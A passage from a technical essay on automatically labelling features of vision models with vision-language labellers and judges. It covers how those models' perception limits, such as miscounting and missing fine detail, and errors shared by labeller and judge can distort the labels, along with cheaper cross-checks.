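where $w_k$ is the feature's direction. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, and $\gamma = 4$ quadruples it. If the activation is 3, quadrupling it adds nine times the direction to the vector. Adding only this change, instead of replacing the vector with the SAE's reconstruction, keeps the reconstruction's other errors out of the picture.

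They alter only the patches that account for most of the feature's activation, pass the vectors through the rest of the encoder, and use a trained decoder to draw the image. In the paired example, altering one feature changes whether the pattern appears in the drawings, and altering the other changes how dense it is. Turning up another feature in ImageNet photographs added green herbs to several scenes.

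Knowing where a feature is active can still mislead a labeller. One of Gu and colleagues' features is active mostly on the background around a bird and less on the bird itself, so a labeller would probably call it "background" or name the foliage. Gu and colleagues interpret it as an "elsewhere" feature, which helps the model represent that an object is present in another part of the image. It was the largest contributor to all three whole-image features that they broke down in detail. If they are right, the feature carries information about the bird, and masks showing where it is active would push the labeller towards the wrong answer.

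A better labeller can't recover a distinction that its exemplars don't contain. It would still help once the reconstructions show that distinction, because someone has to notice that the spots have become denser. The reconstructions are also imperfect, and patch features changed in the intended direction 64% of the time. Whole-image features, which Gu and colleagues alter indirectly through the patch features that drive them, did so 87% of the time.

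### Counting, comparing and fine detail

Sometimes the labeller misses the answer even when the exemplars show it at high enough resolution. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues gave four commercial models simple drawings and asked, for example, whether two circles overlapped or how many rows and columns a grid had. The models averaged 58% accuracy across all tasks and 47% on the grids. Image size made little difference, but spacing the shapes further apart helped a lot.

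Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoders in two small open models. It answered the questions about circles and crossing lines with at least 99.47% accuracy. The encoders' output therefore contained the necessary information, but the language models failed to use it, a problem that higher-resolution images would not fix.

When exemplars are shown in a grid, the labeller also has to avoid mixing up the pictures. The table shows how often the models Wang and colleagues tested gave the correct row and column when a matching picture was present.

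| Model | 4 pictures | 16 pictures | 64 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 12% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4V | 86% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 83% | 19% |

Hoang and colleagues' grid of 36 exemplars falls between the last two columns, so GPT-4V probably had trouble telling the cells apart. A labeller doesn't have to give coordinates, and it can miss several pictures of cats and still answer "cats". But it must notice the exception, such as the one picture of a branch without a bird. When shown the photographs as ten separate images, GPT-4o picked the right one 97% of the time.

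To test whether models notice exceptions, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. Models often answered as if the changed cell still followed the pattern. Photographs are easier to tell apart than tally marks, but the same tendency could lead a labeller to overlook the one exemplar that rules out its first guess.

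The same five models, including GPT-4.1, did badly on altered versions of familiar things, such as birds with three legs and an Adidas logo with four stripes. They answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but on the altered ones they counted correctly only 17% of the time and gave the usual number about 76% of the time. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which is another argument for masks, since the background had apparently encouraged the expected answer.

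#### Results for 2026 models

Most of those results are for models that labs have since replaced. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a table of published scores on the simple-drawings test, lists Qwen3-VL-8B at 61.9 and GPT-5 Nano at 40.2 as of April 2026. Meissen and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B as one of their two labellers. If the scoring was the same, the small models that make labelling a whole dictionary affordable may be little better on this test than the large commercial models of 2024.

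Larger models have improved but still make many mistakes on tests designed to be hard. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) gives scores on PerceptionBench, which tests separate visual skills:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating things | 76.7% | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| Comparing things | 67.0% | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Counting | 62.4% | 59.7% | 52.9% |
| Recognising attributes | 62.1% | 59.4% | 60.9% |
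| Fine-grained recognition | 55.9% | 55.9% | 51.6% |

*HumanSightBench* (2026) includes the newer GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities. Counting remained the weakest ability, with scores from 4.6% to 27.5% across the models. Qwen 3.8 Max scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on colour perception, so the best model overall may not be the best labeller for a particular feature.

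Vision-language models trail people most on tasks that require scanning a picture step by step. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96%.

These scores are not error rates for labels, because test designers choose difficult cases and most labelling only requires naming common things. The results do suggest that the features to worry about are those for number, density, outline and exact position. A labeller that misses such a property will usually name the object that has it, so the label will look reasonable.

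Changing how an image is presented to the model can help as much as changing the model. BabyVision is a set of 388 visual puzzles that need little language. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% on it and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. *ResVision* (2026) describes a method that resizes images more carefully and lets a model inspect details without losing their context. The method raised the average score of four models on BabyVision's fine-grained puzzles from 42% to 78%. On puzzles that involve following a line or path, the score rose only from 40% to 51%.

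Inspecting the image more does not always help. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models tools for examining scientific images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, at 60% against 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 64%.

Very large grids may make the labeller less reliable. In *GPT-5.6 Sol 视觉能力暴涨三倍*, a Chinese news report on tests by the computer-vision company Roboflow, 钟 (2026) reports how OpenAI explained some badly misplaced boxes. OpenAI told Roboflow that GPT-5.6 Sol becomes unstable on images of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more, especially at low reasoning settings. A six-by-six grid is below that size with 256-pixel exemplars but far above it with 896-pixel ones.

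Better labellers should gradually fix these errors, unless resizing has already removed the detail. Until then, a team can send fewer pictures at a time, crop them to the active region, or ask directly about number and density.

### Errors that the labeller and judge share

A team may not notice these mistakes if the judge makes them too. Suppose a unit responds to fine grey stripes, but the labeller can't detect them and writes "plain grey surface". The test set has 100 striped images that activate the unit and 100 other images that don't, 10 of which show plain grey surfaces. A judge that also misses the stripes applies the label to the 100 striped images and the 10 plain ones. It correctly predicts whether the unit activates for 190 of the 200 images, so the label scores 95%. A judge that detects the stripes applies the label only to the 10 plain images. It is correct for 90 images, so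 the label scores 45%.

The subject model can also share the labeller's weakness. Ferrando and colleagues' labeller contains the encoder they study. If that encoder represents wolves and huskies in nearly the same way, a unit may respond to both, and the labeller may describe all the images as wolves. A judge with the same encoder would agree, so the label would score well, but anyone relying on it would wrongly expect the unit to ignore huskies.

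A different encoder can create the opposite problem, where the subject model distinguishes things the labeller can't. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for pairs of photographs with similar vectors in CLIP but different ones in DINOv2. The researchers wrote questions about the visible differences and gave a model credit only if it answered correctly for both pictures. Every model they tested struggled, including GPT-4V. Most open models at the time used CLIP's encoder.

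A DINOv2 unit might fire on only one picture of such a pair, and a labeller built on CLIP would have little information to explain why. Scoring the label by CLIP similarity would not expose a mistake in the label. Gemma 3's encoder is a version of SigLIP, which is similar enough to CLIP that CLIP isn't a fully independent check on Ferrando and colleagues' labels.

However, replacing the encoder may not be enough. In the tests with simple drawings, the errors came from the language model. Vo and colleagues trace their models' errors to facts learned largely from text, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

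*HumanSightBench* gives some idea of how much models' errors overlap. Before its researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed on 461 of 2,876 items, or 16%, in each of three runs. They all failed on 62% of the counting items. If eight models each failed half the items independently, all eight would fail on only 0.4%. Some items are harder than others, and a few may have wrong answer keys, but a second model family can't be expected to catch every error.

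Different models can give the same wrong answer. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a library shelf and asks whether two more books would fit. The gaps are large enough, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on all three attempts. Elorian picked its examples to make this point, so they don't show how often models share an error. *An Exam for Active Observers* found that different models solved mostly different problems, but they solved so few that a large overlap was unlikely.

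### Checks that don't depend on the same eyes

The cheapest check is to rescore a sample of labels with a judge from another model family. At the prices calculated earlier, scoring a thousand random labels with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $141. Meissen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether it missed its own mistakes. Labels on which the two judges disagree sharply are worth inspecting by hand.

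Using a judge from a different model family from the labeller matters even more if the judge chooses between competing labels. *VIABLE* (2026), which tests models as judges of visual assistance for blind people, also measures their self-preference. GPT-5.4 scored 94.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.3, where lower is better, while the small open model Kimi-VL-A3B scored 14.8. The detection score is less exposed to this bias because it is a classification task.

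The best judge also depends on the task. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest errors when comparing two outputs. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse at that but was competitive when scoring single image descriptions against a detailed rubric.

Human raters can catch errors that all the models share. People find the simple drawings easy, and Zhang and colleagues' experts were stricter than GPT-4o. Oikarinen and colleagues paid 72 cents per label, so checking 200 labels at that rate would cost $144. But ordinary raters may miss differences between similar birds or between tissue images.

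Researchers can use generated or edited images to test a label without relying on a model to judge what a picture shows. If a feature is labelled "bird" and an exemplar shows a bird on a branch, they can remove the bird, keep the branch, and run the subject model again. If the activation stays the same, the label is wrong, regardless of the labeller's and judge's outputs for the original image. Someone still has to confirm that the edit removed the bird and changed nothing else.

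Changing the feature directly doesn't depend on which exemplars are chosen, and it is the only one of these checks that tries to separate properties that always occur together. In Ferrando and colleagues' version, the labeller describes the result through the same encoder, so the check can miss weaknesses that the labeller shares with the subject model. Gu and colleagues' version produces pictures that a person can compare, but it needs a decoder trained for the subject model's encoder.
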